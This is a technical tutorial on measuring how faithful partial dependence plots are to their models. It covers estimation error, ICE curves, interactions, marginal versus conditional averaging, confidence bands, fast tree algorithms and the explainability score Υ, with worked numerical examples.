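# Measuring whether a partial dependence plot is faithful to its model

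## What a partial dependence plot shows and what it can be faithful to

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one of its inputs, called features, changes. The model can be anything that turns a row of input values into a number, such as a linear regression, a random forest or a neural network. For a classifier, the number is usually the probability of a class. Drawing the plot requires only feeding the model rows and collecting its predictions, so it works even for models whose formulas are too long to read. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the plot together with gradient boosting, a method that builds a predictor out of many small decision trees.

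In a typical example from the book chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar fitted a random forest (an average over many decision trees) to daily counts of bicycle rentals and plotted the predicted count against temperature. The curve climbs until about 20 degrees Celsius, flattens, and drops slightly around 30. People mostly judge such a plot by eye, and believe it if the shape looks sensible. This is a weak test, because a plot can look sensible while leaving out most of what the model does with a feature. An accurate plot can also look strange if the model itself behaves strangely.

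### The curve and its estimate

Write f for the model, X for a random row of features from the population, and X_-j for all the features in that row except feature j. The partial dependence function of feature j is

PD_j(x_j) = E[f(x_j, X_-j)]

where E stands for the average over X_-j. So PD_j(x_j) is the average prediction when feature j has the value x_j in every case and all the other features keep the values they have in the population. The graph of this function is the partial dependence curve, or PD curve.

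Nobody knows the population exactly, so in practice the average runs over the n rows of a dataset:

estimated PD_j(v) = (1/n) · [f(v, row 1's other features) + … + f(v, row n's other features)]

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a grid of values for feature j. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, repeat the usual advice to place the grid points at quantiles of the feature, so that they lie densest where the data do.
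2. Take one grid value v, copy the dataset, and write v into column j of every row. Leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the altered copy and average the n predictions. The result is the height of the curve at v.
4. Repeat for the other grid values and join the points.

Each grid value requires one full pass over the data, according to *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn. A single curve with 25 grid values and 300 rows therefore takes 7,500 predictions.

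A model with two features is small enough to do all of this on paper:

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2

Let both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), with correlation ρ between them. To get PD1, hold x1 fixed and average over X2:

PD1(x1) = E[2·x1 + X2 + x1·X2] = 2·x1 + E[X2] + x1·E[X2] = 2·x1

because X2 has mean 0. In the same way PD2(x2) = 2·E[X1] + x2 + x2·E[X1] = x2. The correlation ρ appears in neither calculation, since each one uses the distribution of a single feature by itself. Both curves therefore hold for every ρ, whether the features are unrelated or nearly identical.

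We now treat the distribution as unknown and use only five invented rows. The table gives each row and the model's prediction after step 2 replaces x1 with −1, 0 or 1.

| Row | x1 | x2 | Actual prediction | With x1 = −1 | With x1 = 0 | With x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
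| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | −2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Average | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | −2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The bottom row of the last three columns gives the estimated PD curve as −2, 0.2 and 2.4, where the true values are −2, 0 and 2. The estimate is the line 2.2·x1 + 0.2, which differs from the true line because x2 happens to average 0.2 in these rows instead of 0. The estimate of PD2 from the same rows is exactly x2 because x1 happens to average 0.

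### What the average leaves out

Each row of the table has its own curve. Row A's prediction goes from −2 to 0 as x1 goes from −1 to 1, while row D's goes from −2 to 4. A curve for a single observation is called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) named these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* and argued for plotting all of them. The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves. Friedman's original paper had already suggested computing the function for a few randomly chosen settings of the other features and comparing the results with the average curve.

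Goldstein and colleagues used a simulation to show that a PD curve can miss a feature's effect. They drew 1,000 observations in which the outcome falls with slope 5 in a feature X2 when a third feature is negative, and rises with slope 5 otherwise. They then fitted a gradient boosting model and drew the PD curve for X2, which was nearly flat, as if X2 did not matter. The ICE plot of the same model shows rising and falling lines that form a cross.

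The cause is an interaction. A model has no interactions if its output is a sum of functions of single features, such as g(x1) + h(x2). The part of the output that can't be written as such a sum is interaction, and the part that depends on one feature alone is that feature's main effect. In the example model, 2·x1 and x2 are the main effects and x1·x2 is the interaction. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, showed how to check this definition with PD functions. If feature j interacts with no other feature, the model (shifted to average zero) equals the PD function of j plus the PD function of all the remaining features together. The ICE curves for j then differ only in height.

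The split into main effect and interaction depends on the distribution of the features as well as on the formula. *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020) uses a model of the same form, 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2, where x1 averages 10. The coefficient of x2 is negative, but the PD curve for x2 is 210 + 0.5·x2, which rises. The rise is correct because the product term adds 1 to the slope when x1 is at its average of 10. In the example model both features average zero, so the product term adds nothing to either curve and the main effects can be read directly from the formula.

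Friedman named two situations in which the PD curve completely describes the nature of a feature's influence: when the feature's contribution is a separate term in a sum, and when it is a separate factor in a product. With a product, though, the curve can slope the wrong way for some individual cases. The example model can be rewritten as (x1 + 1)·(x2 + 2) − 2, a pure product apart from the constant, and PD2 correctly shows a straight line. But the slope of an individual ICE curve for x2 is 1 + x1, which is negative in the roughly 16% of cases where x1 is below −1. In those cases, raising x2 lowers the prediction, while the PD curve goes up.

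### Centring, and R²

The height of a PD curve is mostly a nuisance when comparing or adding curves, so the curve is usually centred. For scoring, this means subtracting the curve's mean over the data, computed at each row's own value of the feature, so that the centred curve averages zero. For the five rows above, the mean of 2.2·x1 + 0.2 is 0.2, so the centred estimate is 2.2·x1.

Two other conventions cause trouble here. Goldstein and colleagues' "centred ICE" plot sets every curve to zero at one chosen point, typically the smallest observed value, and scikit-learn does the same at the left end of the axis. This makes it easier to see curves fan out, but it leaves them at the wrong level for adding up. The second convention subtracts the model's average prediction from each curve. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) does this in its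 theory, which assumes unrelated features. Under that assumption, the average prediction equals each curve's own average. With correlated features the two averages can differ. In the example model, the average prediction is ρ, because the average of x1·x2 is ρ, while PD1 and PD2 already average zero. In the five rows, the two averages are 0.85 and 0.2.

Most of the scores for such curves are versions of R². Given a list of target numbers and a list of guesses at them,

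R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the guesses) / (sum of squared deviations of the targets from their mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect set of guesses, 0 for guessing the mean every time, and negative for anything worse than that. With the five actual predictions in the table as targets, guessing 0.85 every time scores 0 and guessing 0 every time scores about −0.09. What R² measures depends on the targets. Selbæk and Hammer compute it once against the real outcomes and once against the model's own predictions, and only the second measures how well a description fits the model.

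### Two ways to average over the other features

PD_j averages over the marginal distribution of the other features, which is their distribution in the whole population. The alternative is to average over their conditional distribution, which is their distribution among cases that have the given value of feature j. For example, if a model predicts walking speed from height and weight, the PD curve at a height of two metres averages over everyone's weights, while a conditional curve averages only over the weights of people who are two metres tall.

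The two agree when the features are independent because, as Selbæk and Hammer show, conditioning on x_j then leaves the distribution of X_-j unchanged. They can differ under feature dependence, which means any statistical relation between features. Correlation, the most common measure of dependence, captures only the linear part. If x1 is standard normal and x2 is its square, their correlation is zero even though x1 completely determines x2.

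In the example model the conditional curve is easy to get. Among cases with X1 = x1, the other feature averages ρ·x1, so

E[f(X) | X1 = x1] = 2·x1 + ρ·x1 + ρ·x1²

When ρ = 0.8, the PD curve is 4 at x1 = 2 and the conditional curve is 8.8. At x1 = −2, they are −4 and −2.4. Both are correct averages of the same model. The conditional curve has two extra terms: ρ·x1 is the effect of x2, which tends to be high when x1 is high, and ρ·x1² is the interaction averaged over the values of x2 that usually go with each x1.

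Friedman rejected the conditional average for this purpose because it mixes the model's dependence on the chosen feature with associations among the features. This objection is strongest for a feature the model ignores. If the example model is reduced to f = 2·x1, the PD curve for x2 is flat at zero, as it should be, but the conditional curve is 2ρ·x2. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove a similar result for models of time until an event, where a feature with no direct effect has a marginal effect of zero but a nonzero conditional effect.

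There is a case for the conditional average all the same, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make it with SHAP values. A SHAP value is a feature's contribution to one prediction, computed by averaging the change it brings over all the orders in which features can be added. The computation needs an average over the features not yet added, so the same choice arises. Chen and colleagues ran two tests:

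- For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, up to ten of them, and tracked the predicted risk. The ranking from the marginal version (which they call interventional) cut the risk much more.
- For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, they ranked the genes and counted how many of the 40 came out near the top. The conditional version found more of them, since it spreads credit to genes that are correlated with the ones the model happened to pick.

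They conclude that the marginal version is true to the model and the conditional version is true to the data, and that the choice between them depends on the application. For testing whether a plot is faithful to its model, the marginal average is therefore fairly clearly the right choice. Its drawback is that the model has to make predictions for combinations of features that hardly occur. Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves, from *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016), are an attempt to avoid this by building up a feature's effect from small changes in the prediction at observed data points.

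Apley points out that "marginal plot" often means a plot of the conditional average, while some software uses it for a partial dependence plot. Because the term is ambiguous, the formula is worth checking before comparing numbers from different sources.

### What "faithful" can mean

Someone who asks whether a partial dependence plot is faithful could be asking any of five things.

- Does the drawn curve equal the model's true average response? The five-row estimate has slope 2.2 where the model's own PD curve has slope 2. This is estimation error, and more rows shrink it.
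- How much of the model's predictions does the curve account for? PD1 = 2·x1 is exactly right as an average, but with independent features the predictions at x1 = 1 scatter around the curve's value of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Someone who knew only the curve would often be far off.
- Does the curve hide differences between cases? PD2 rises for everyone, and the model's response to x2 falls for 16% of cases.
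- Does the curve rest on realistic inputs? In the walking-speed model, Molnar notes, the average at two metres can include people who weigh less than 50 kg. A model has learned nothing about such people, and its predictions for them still count towards the curve.
- Does the model itself match the world?

Whether the model matches the world is a separate question from the others, and the one people most often confuse with them. Changing a feature and observing the prediction is an experiment on the model, so the curve is causal for the model but, as Molnar says, not necessarily for the real world. Friedman and Popescu explain that when features are highly correlated, even a very accurate model can contain large interactions that the real relationship lacks, because an interaction between two nearly identical features fits the data about as well as a curved effect of one of them. A plot that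 showed those interactions would be faithful to the model but wrong about the world. For this reason, Heiß and colleagues distinguish three curves: the estimate from data, the fitted model's exact PD curve, and the PD curve of the true relationship the model is meant to approximate, which is known only in simulations.

The other four questions concern only the model, and they need separate scores because a curve can do well on one and badly on another. With ρ = 0, the example model's PD curves are computed entirely from realistic inputs, but the interaction still makes individual cases disagree with them. If the product term is removed and ρ is set to 0.95, the disagreement disappears because every ICE curve for x1 has slope 2. However, the averages now include rows such as x1 = 2 with x2 = −2, which a real dataset would almost never contain. This doesn't matter for the formula 2·x1 + x2,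 which is the same everywhere, but a random forest trained on those data would have to extrapolate to such rows.

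## Estimating the curve accurately before scoring it

A partial dependence plot is scored from its estimated curve, so any error in the estimate affects the score. The five-row estimate, with its slope of 2.2 instead of 2, would score lower because it averages too few rows. The error depends on how many rows are averaged, which rows they are, and where the grid points go.

### How many rows, and which

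At each grid value v, the estimate is an ordinary average of n predictions. The variance of an average of n independent numbers is the variance of one of them divided by n, which gives the formula that Heiß and colleagues use:

Var[estimated PD_j(v)] = (1/n) · Var[f(v, X_-j)]

The variance on the right is the spread of the ICE curves at v. Much of that spread often comes from differences in height, because one row's other features push its whole curve above another's. Centring each ICE curve, by subtracting its own average over feature j, removes these differences and leaves only differences in shape. Without interactions, all the curves have the same shape, so the centred estimate has no variance, however few rows it uses.

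In the example model with ρ = 0, a row's ICE curve for x1 is 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2. Its average over x1 is x2, so the centred ICE curve is 2·x1 + x1·x2. Across rows this has variance x1², and therefore

standard deviation of the centred estimate at x1 = |x1| / √n

At x1 = 2 with 100 rows, the standard error is 0.2, or about 5% of the curve's value of 4. Reducing it to 1% takes 2,500 rows, because the standard error falls as 1/√n. If the model has no product term, every centred ICE curve is 2·x1, so a single row gives the exact answer.

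Centring increases the error at some values of x1. At x1 = −1, the uncentred estimate's standard deviation, |1 + x1|/√n, is zero (all five rows in the earlier table gave −2 there), while the centred estimate's is 1/√n. The formula for the centred estimate assumes that the centring uses the true average of x1. In practice the average comes from the same n rows, which shifts the whole curve vertically by about 2/√n without changing its shape.

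Most models have no formula to work from, but the same calculation can be done on data. The standard error at each grid value is the standard deviation of the centred ICE curves at that value, divided by √n. For the five rows at x1 = 1, the centred ICE values are 1, 2.5, 1.5, 3 and 3. Their mean is 2.2 and their standard deviation is 0.91, so the standard error is 0.41. The true value is 2, so the estimate is off by about half a standard error.

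More rows help only if they come from the population of interest. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, give the example of a fraud model that a company will apply to future customers, and current customers stand in for them. If x2 averages 0 among current customers and 1 among future ones, the example model's PD curve is 2·x1 for the first group and 3·x1 + 1 for the second, so adding more current customers would not reveal the second curve.

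### Where to put the grid points

The usual quantile grid makes sense for scoring because a score over the data uses the curve at the values found in the rows, interpolating wherever the grid has no point. The alternative is an even grid, with points equally spaced between the smallest and largest values.

Grid spacing also affects any error averaged over the grid. The centred estimate above has variance x1²/n, which averages about 1/n over a fine quantile grid and about 3/n over an even grid from −3 to 3. The curve and the rows are the same in both cases, but the average is higher on the even grid because it gives rare extreme values as much weight as common ones.

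Either kind of grid can miss something narrow. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, imagine a model of television ratings with a spike in viewers between 11:30 and 13:00. A grid with points at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 shows no trace of it. In another of their examples, a fraud model singles out users who left their annual salary at the default of 60,000, and even 1,000 sampled values might miss that one number. (A quantile grid would land on it if enough users left the default in place.)

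A tree's prediction changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's split thresholds, so the PD curve of a tree ensemble is a step function that can jump only at those thresholds. Wettenstein and colleagues compute the curve at these thresholds and call the result a full PDP. For the transaction amount in a fraud dataset, 66 thresholds reproduced the whole curve, while 100 evenly spaced points still blurred its jumps.

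### Four sources of error

Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that the usual estimate makes two approximations. It uses a fitted model in place of the true relationship, and the observed rows in place of the distribution of the features. To account for both, Heiß and colleagues measure how far, on average, the estimated curve of a fitted model lies from the PD curve of the true relationship at a fixed value v. They average over repeated training and over repeated draws of the rows used for the curve.

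mean squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the systematic error of the learning algorithm, averaged over the other features. If an algorithm keeps flattening a steep effect, its PD curves come out too flat on average.
- Estimation bias is a systematic gap between the estimated curve and the fitted model's exact curve. It is zero when the rows are independent of the model, which held-out rows are. Training rows are not independent, because the model adapted to them, and the theory can't rule out a bias there.
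- Model variance is the variation in the exact PD curve from one training run to the next. It can't exceed the average variance of the predictions themselves.
- Estimation variance is the 1/n term from above, averaged over the fitted models.

Suppose the example formula is the truth, and a learning algorithm reproduces it exactly except for the coefficient of x1, which averages 1.8 over repeated training with a standard deviation of 0.1. At x1 = 2, the true centred curve is 4 and the fitted curves average 3.6, so the model bias is −0.4 and adds 0.16 to the expected squared error. The model variance adds 0.2² = 0.04. With 100 held-out rows, the estimation variance adds another 0.04, for a total of 0.24. Using 10,000 rows cuts the estimation variance to 0.0004, but the total only falls to about 0.20.

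Whether that matters depends on the claim. Only the two estimation terms matter for checking whether a plot is faithful to one fitted model, and 10,000 rows are nearly enough to settle that question. If this particular model happens to have the coefficient 1.7, a curve through 3.4 at x1 = 2 is correct. A claim about how the world responds to x1 must account for all four terms.

Liu and colleagues note that the data can identify the true relationship's PD curve only if the features are independent or if a further assumption, such as a parametric formula, specifies what happens at feature combinations missing from the data. Computing the model's own PD curve requires no such assumption, because anyone can evaluate the model at any combination.

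### Training rows, held-out rows or cross-validation

Practitioners disagree about which rows to use, as Heiß and colleagues found in forums and software documentation. Some prefer the training data because there is more of it. Others prefer held-out data because the model may have overfitted, meaning that it has learned the noise in its training rows along with the pattern. To settle this, Heiß and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the truth. It used three data settings:

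- a formula with an interaction and two strongly correlated features, x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2 with correlation 0.9;
- Friedman1, a standard test function with a curved interaction between x1 and x2, several separate effects, and independent features;
- a physics formula for the interference of two waves.

Each setting also had two dummy features with no effect. In each setting, the researchers trained a generalised additive model (a sum of smooth spline curves, here with terms for pairs of features) and a model from XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting library. They tuned one version of each model to predict well and deliberately overfit another. The datasets had 1,250 or 10,000 rows, and the researchers repeated every combination 30 times with fresh data.

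Heiß and colleagues then estimated the curves in three ways. The training strategy fitted the model on all rows and drew the curve from the same rows. The validation strategy fitted the model on 80% of the rows and drew the curve from the other 20%. Cross-validation split the data into five parts and fitted five models, each leaving out one part. It then drew each model's curve from the part left out and averaged the five curves. They computed every curve at 100 quantile grid points and centred the curves before comparing them.

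Estimating the curve on training rows added no visible bias. For the tuned XGBoost model in the correlated setting with 10,000 rows, the bias of the curve for x1 was 0.414 on training data, 0.420 on validation data and 0.422 with cross-validation. Nearly all of this must be model bias, because it also appears on held-out rows, where estimation bias is zero. The tuned additive model, whose form suits this formula, had a bias of about 0.02.

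The variances did differ. These are the results for XGBoost on x1 in Friedman1 with 1,250 rows:

| Model | Rows used for the curve | Total variance | From refitting the model | From estimating the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Training | 0.0217 | 0.0209 | 0.0008 |
| Tuned | Validation | 0.0280 | 0.0241 | 0.0039 |
| Tuned | Cross-validation | 0.0190 | 0.0182 | 0.0008 |
| Overfitted | Training | 0.0862 | 0.0833 | 0.0029 |
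| Overfitted | Validation | 0.1120 | 0.0974 | 0.0146 |
| Overfitted | Cross-validation | 0.0460 | 0.0432 | 0.0028 |

The validation set has a fifth of the rows, so its estimation variance is about five times as large, as expected from the 1/n rule. With training rows, refitting accounts for about 96% of the total variance in both models. Because cross-validation averages five fits, it roughly halves the total variance for the overfitted model, but it reduces the tuned model's variance only a little. The errors against the truth follow the same pattern. For the tuned additive model on x1 in the correlated setting with 1,250 rows, the mean squared error was 0.0051 with training data, 0.0053 with cross-validation and 0.0089 with validation data.

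The estimation variance of a centred curve depends on the interactions in the fitted model, whether or not the true function has them. The feature x4 has no interactions in Friedman1, so its centred curve would have no estimation variance if the model matched the true function. For the overfitted XGBoost model, however, it had as much as x1 (0.0029 on training rows). Heiß and colleagues explain that XGBoost can learn interactions that the true function lacks. When they computed curves directly from the true function, with between 10 and a million rows, the error for x1 fell roughly as 1/n and the error for x4 was negligible at every size.

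Training rows probably did so little harm mainly because computing a PD curve doesn't use the outcomes. It also overwrites the feature in every row before predicting, so most of the predictions in the average are for rows the model never saw, though nobody has proved that this explains the result. Heiß and colleagues mention that the choice of rows does matter for permutation feature importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops after someone shuffles a feature. That method compares predictions with outcomes the model may have memorised. The evidence on PD curves comes from only two kinds of model and at most seven features, so it is worth comparing the two curves directly for a high-dimensional model that has memorised its data.

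ALE curves depend more on the number of rows, because each average uses only the rows in one narrow bin of the feature. For the tuned additive model in the correlated setting with 1,250 rows, the mean squared error of the ALE curve for x1 was 0.0022 on training data, 0.0148 on validation data and 0.0103 with cross-validation.

Heiß and colleagues recommend training data or cross-validation, which seems right for their purpose of estimating the true effect. Cross-validation is unsuitable for testing faithfulness to a particular model, because it averages over five other models and so removes real differences between models that a faithful plot should show. It is better to keep the one model fixed and average over as many rows as possible, with a check on held-out rows if the model may have overfitted.

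### Confidence bands and rival models

A curve plotted without an uncertainty band doesn't show any of these errors. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) imagine a researcher with records of 918 heart patients. She picks a random forest because it predicts slightly better than logistic regression (a mean squared error of 0.125 against 0.130 for the predicted probabilities). Her curve for age, which averages over the conditional distribution, rises with a small bump around 55. She can't tell whether the bump comes from the disease, this particular forest, or the sampling used to estimate the curve.

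One of two possible targets is the model-PD, the curve of one fitted model, and its band covers only the estimation error. At each grid value, the band is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, as for any average. For the five rows at x1 = 1, the centred estimate is 2.2 with a standard error of 0.41, so the 95% band runs from about 1.1 to 3.3.

The learner-PD is the average curve over all the models that the same algorithm might have produced. To estimate it, one trains the model k times on different samples, computes a curve each time, and averages the curves. The spread of the k curves gives the confidence band, using a multiplier from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, as *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes. With only one dataset, the k training samples have to overlap, so the curves resemble each other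 more than curves from fresh data would, and the band is too narrow. Molnar and colleagues adjust for this with a correction from research on estimating model performance, where the same problem arises.

The second band can be much wider than the first. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) plots both bands for a model that predicts students' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades and other information. Most of the uncertainty appears to come from the model. For Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17, the true average could be far from the curve. Refitting was also the main source of uncertainty in the simulation above.

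Some published bands use percentiles instead. In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) drew 100 bootstrap samples (samples of the same data with replacement) from the questionnaire scores of 34,646 adults and trained a random forest on each. They then plotted the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 100 curves, which shows roughly where the curve of one more forest would fall. Readers need to know which kind of band a plot shows, because a t-based band describes uncertainty about the average curve and keeps shrinking as k grows, even if the individual curves vary as much as before.

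All of these bands hold the learning algorithm fixed. Different algorithms can predict about equally well and still produce different curves. The set of models whose performance is close to the best is called the Rashomon set. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) trained up to about 20 models on each of 35 datasets with an automatic tool and kept those whose error was within 5% of the best. They averaged these models' PD curves, put a bootstrap band around the average, and measured coverage, the share of grid points at which the best model's curve lies inside the band. Coverage was below 70% on 15 of the 29 datasets with a coverage figure. It tended to be lower where more of the models came close to the best (a rank correlation of −0.53).

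That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The band surrounds the average curve, so it tends to narrow as the set grows, and the best model's curve then falls outside more easily. With only two or three near-equal models, the bootstrap band stretches from the lowest curve to the highest, so it has to include the best model's. Seven datasets with two or three such models, including cars and kin8nm, all have coverage of 0.96 or more. The width of the band is more informative. For house prices in King County, five near-equal models gave an average width of about 77,000, compared with a typical prediction error of about 110,000. For health insurance, 17 models gave a width of 1.5, compared with an error of 14.7.

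A plot can be faithful to its own model despite this disagreement. The disagreement is a reason for doubt only when someone uses one of the curves to draw conclusions about house prices.

### What the computation costs

Wettenstein and colleagues timed the direct method, which makes a full pass over the data for every grid value, on a fraud dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features. Five grid values per feature required about 940 million predictions, which took scikit-learn 58.5 minutes with a model of 100 trees. They estimated that 100 grid values per feature would take 19 hours.

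For decision trees there is a faster exact method. Each leaf of a tree is a box: a range for each feature, together with a predicted value. Liu and colleagues, whose algorithm is called FastPD, rewrite the estimated PD curve as a sum over leaves:

estimated PD_j(v) = sum over the leaves whose range for feature j contains v of [leaf value × share of rows whose other features lie in the leaf's ranges]

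The shares don't depend on the exact value of v, so the algorithm can count them in one pass over the data and then look them up for any number of grid values. Its running time grows with the number of rows plus the number of grid values, while the direct method's running time grows with their product.

Suppose a tree predicts 10 if x1 > −0.25 and x2 > 0, and 0 otherwise. Only the leaf with value 10 contributes to the PD curve for x1 at x1 = 1. Three of the five example rows (B, D and E) have x2 > 0, so the PD value there is 10 × 3/5 = 6.

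An older shortcut, from Friedman's 2001 paper, is fast but approximate. It weights each branch by the number of training rows that reached it. If the tree splits on x1 first, rows C, D and E go down the right-hand branch, and two of those three have x2 > 0, so the shortcut gives 10 × 2/3, or about 6.7. If the tree splits on x2 first, its predictions are identical, but the shortcut gives 6. The results differ because the rows in a branch have already passed the earlier splits, so with correlated features they no longer represent the whole population. Liu and colleagues prove that SHAP values computed from the same approximation can differ between two trees with identical predictions, and that more data doesn't always make them converge to the right value. In scikit-learn, the shortcut is called "recursion" and the exact method is called "brute". Anyone who scores a tree model should choose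 between them deliberately, since more rows may not remove the shortcut's error.

The exact algorithms are fast enough that there is little reason to use the shortcut. On the fraud data, FastPD took 99 seconds for all the features. WOODELF++, which works along each path from the root of a tree to a leaf, took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, whether the grid had 5 values or 100. The full PDPs, with a point at every threshold, took 12 seconds. For joint curves of every pair of features, Wettenstein and colleagues estimated that scikit-learn would take 35 days and measured 19 seconds for their own method.

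Neural networks and other models without trees still need the direct method. Liu and colleagues mention training a tree ensemble to imitate such a model and explaining the ensemble instead, but the curve is then faithful to the imitation, whose errors add to all the others. Averaging over fewer rows is usually a better way to reduce computation, because the standard error shows how much accuracy is lost. With 2,500 randomly chosen rows, the fraud computation above would need about 5 million predictions instead of 940 million.

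## Scoring one curve by the share of predictions it accounts for

An accurately estimated PD curve can still be a poor guide to individual predictions. PD1 = 2·x1 is an example in the model f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2. In *How Much Can We See?*, Szepannek (2019) proposed a score called explainability, written Υ (upsilon), that measures how closely a curve matches the predictions.

### From squared errors to a share

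Suppose someone knows only the value of feature j in each case and reads the prediction off the PD curve. The expected squared error of these guesses is E[(f(X) − PD_j(X_j))²]. Someone who knows nothing about the case can only guess the model's average prediction every time, and the expected squared error is then the variance of the predictions, Var(f). Explainability is the share of this second error that the curve removes:

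Υ_j = 1 − E[(f(X) − PD_j(X_j))²] / Var(f)

This score is an R² with the model's predictions as targets and the curve's heights as guesses. It doesn't use the real outcomes. The formula uses the raw curve rather than the centred one because the guesses have to be at the same level as the predictions.

The same formula works for a set of features s. PD_s is the average prediction when the features in s are held at given values and the rest vary as they do in the data. If s contains every feature, nothing is left to average over, so PD_s is the model itself and Υ is 1. If s is empty, PD_s is the average prediction and Υ is 0.

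In the example model with ρ = 0, the three terms 2·x1, x2 and x1·x2 are uncorrelated and have variances 4, 1 and 1, so Var(f) = 6. PD1 leaves x2 + x1·x2 unexplained, with an expected square of 2. PD2 leaves 2·x1 + x1·x2, with an expected square of 5. Therefore

Υ for x1 = 1 − 2/6 = 0.667
Υ for x2 = 1 − 5/6 = 0.167

The two scores add up to 0.833, and the missing sixth is the interaction. This is a general pattern for independent features, for which the PD function is also the conditional average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that the main effects are then uncorrelated with one another and with the interactions. Deviations from a conditional average are uncorrelated with that average, so Var(f) splits exactly into the variance of the curve and the error around it:

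Υ_j = Var(PD_j) / Var(f)

For x1 this gives 4/6, as before. When the features are independent, no score is negative, the single-feature scores add up to at most 1, and any shortfall from 1 is due to interactions. All three can fail when the features are dependent.

### Computing the score

*How much do we see?* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2023) applies the score to credit risk models and discusses how much computation it requires.

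1. Run the model on the n rows, keep the predictions, and compute their variance.
2. Take row i's value of feature j, write it into column j of every row, and average the n new predictions. The result is the PD value for row i.
3. Do this for every row.
4. Average the squared differences between each row's prediction and its PD value. Divide by the variance from step 1 and subtract the result from 1.

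For the five example rows, the estimated curve 2.2·x1 + 0.2 gives PD values of −3.1, −0.9, 0.2, 1.3 and 3.5, and the actual predictions are −2.5, −0.75, −0.5, 2.5 and 5.5. The squared differences add up to 6.31 and the squared deviations of the predictions from their mean add up to 39.95, so Υ is 1 − 6.31/39.95 = 0.84. The same calculation for x2 gives 0.34. Both are well above the population values, which shows that Υ can be inaccurate when estimated from a small sample.

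Step 3 requires a lot of computation. Drawing a plot requires the curve at perhaps 25 grid values, but computing Υ requires it at each row's value, so the number of predictions grows as n². That means a million predictions per feature for 1,000 rows and ten billion for 100,000. A categorical feature requires far fewer, since the curve has only one value per category. Szepannek and Lübke suggest scoring a random subsample of the rows. They repeated this 50 times at each of several subsample sizes, and the scores varied more when the subsamples were smaller.

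Each average can also use fewer rows. If the features are independent and the curve is estimated from m separate rows, the estimation error lowers the expected score by only (1 − Υ)/m. For x1 in the example model, using 100 rows lowers the expected score by about 0.003. So 2,000 scored rows with 100 rows in each average, or 200,000 predictions, will often be enough. For tree ensembles, the exact algorithms of the previous section can compute the curve at every row's value with little computation.

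The choice between training and held-out rows matters more for Υ than for the curve, because Υ also uses the model's predictions for the unaltered rows. When a random forest has memorised its training data, each training prediction is pulled towards that row's own outcome, and no PD curve can capture that variation. Υ is therefore probably lower on training rows than on held-out ones. Szepannek and Lübke trained their forest on the whole dataset and scored it on the same rows, so their figures may be somewhat low.

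A scatterplot shows where the error comes from. Each row is a point, with its PD value on one axis and its actual prediction on the other. If the curve matched every prediction, all the points would lie on the diagonal. Szepannek also plotted the predictions against the feature's values on an ordinary PD plot. For one feature of a house price model, the curve appeared systematically too high at large values, which could not have been seen from Υ alone. For a surface over two features, one can plot the rows by their two feature values and colour each by the difference between surface and prediction.

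### Published scores

In the first example, Szepannek simulates an outcome equal to 5·X1 + 3·X2 plus noise, where X1 and X2 are independent standard normal features. He then trains a random forest with default settings to predict it. Υ is 0.786 for X1 and 0.356 for X2. Computed on the noise-free formula instead of the forest, Υ would be 25/34 = 0.735 and 9/34 = 0.265.

The forest's two scores add up to 1.14. If the features are independent, the sum can't exceed 1 in the population for any model, so the forest's departures from the straight-line formula can't explain the excess on their own. The most likely cause is that the two features happened to be correlated in the sample. For the formula 5·X1 + 3·X2, a sample correlation of about 0.19 is enough to bring the sum to 1.14. Such a correlation would be unremarkable in 50 rows and very unlikely in 1,000, but Szepannek doesn't give the number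 of rows. The same problem appears in the five example rows, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.80 and the scores of 0.84 and 0.34 add up to 1.18.

The second example is a random forest that predicts house values in 506 districts around Boston from 15 features. The percentage of lower-status residents scores 0.512, the average number of rooms scores 0.410, and no other feature scores above 0.085. The joint PD function of these two features scores 0.759.

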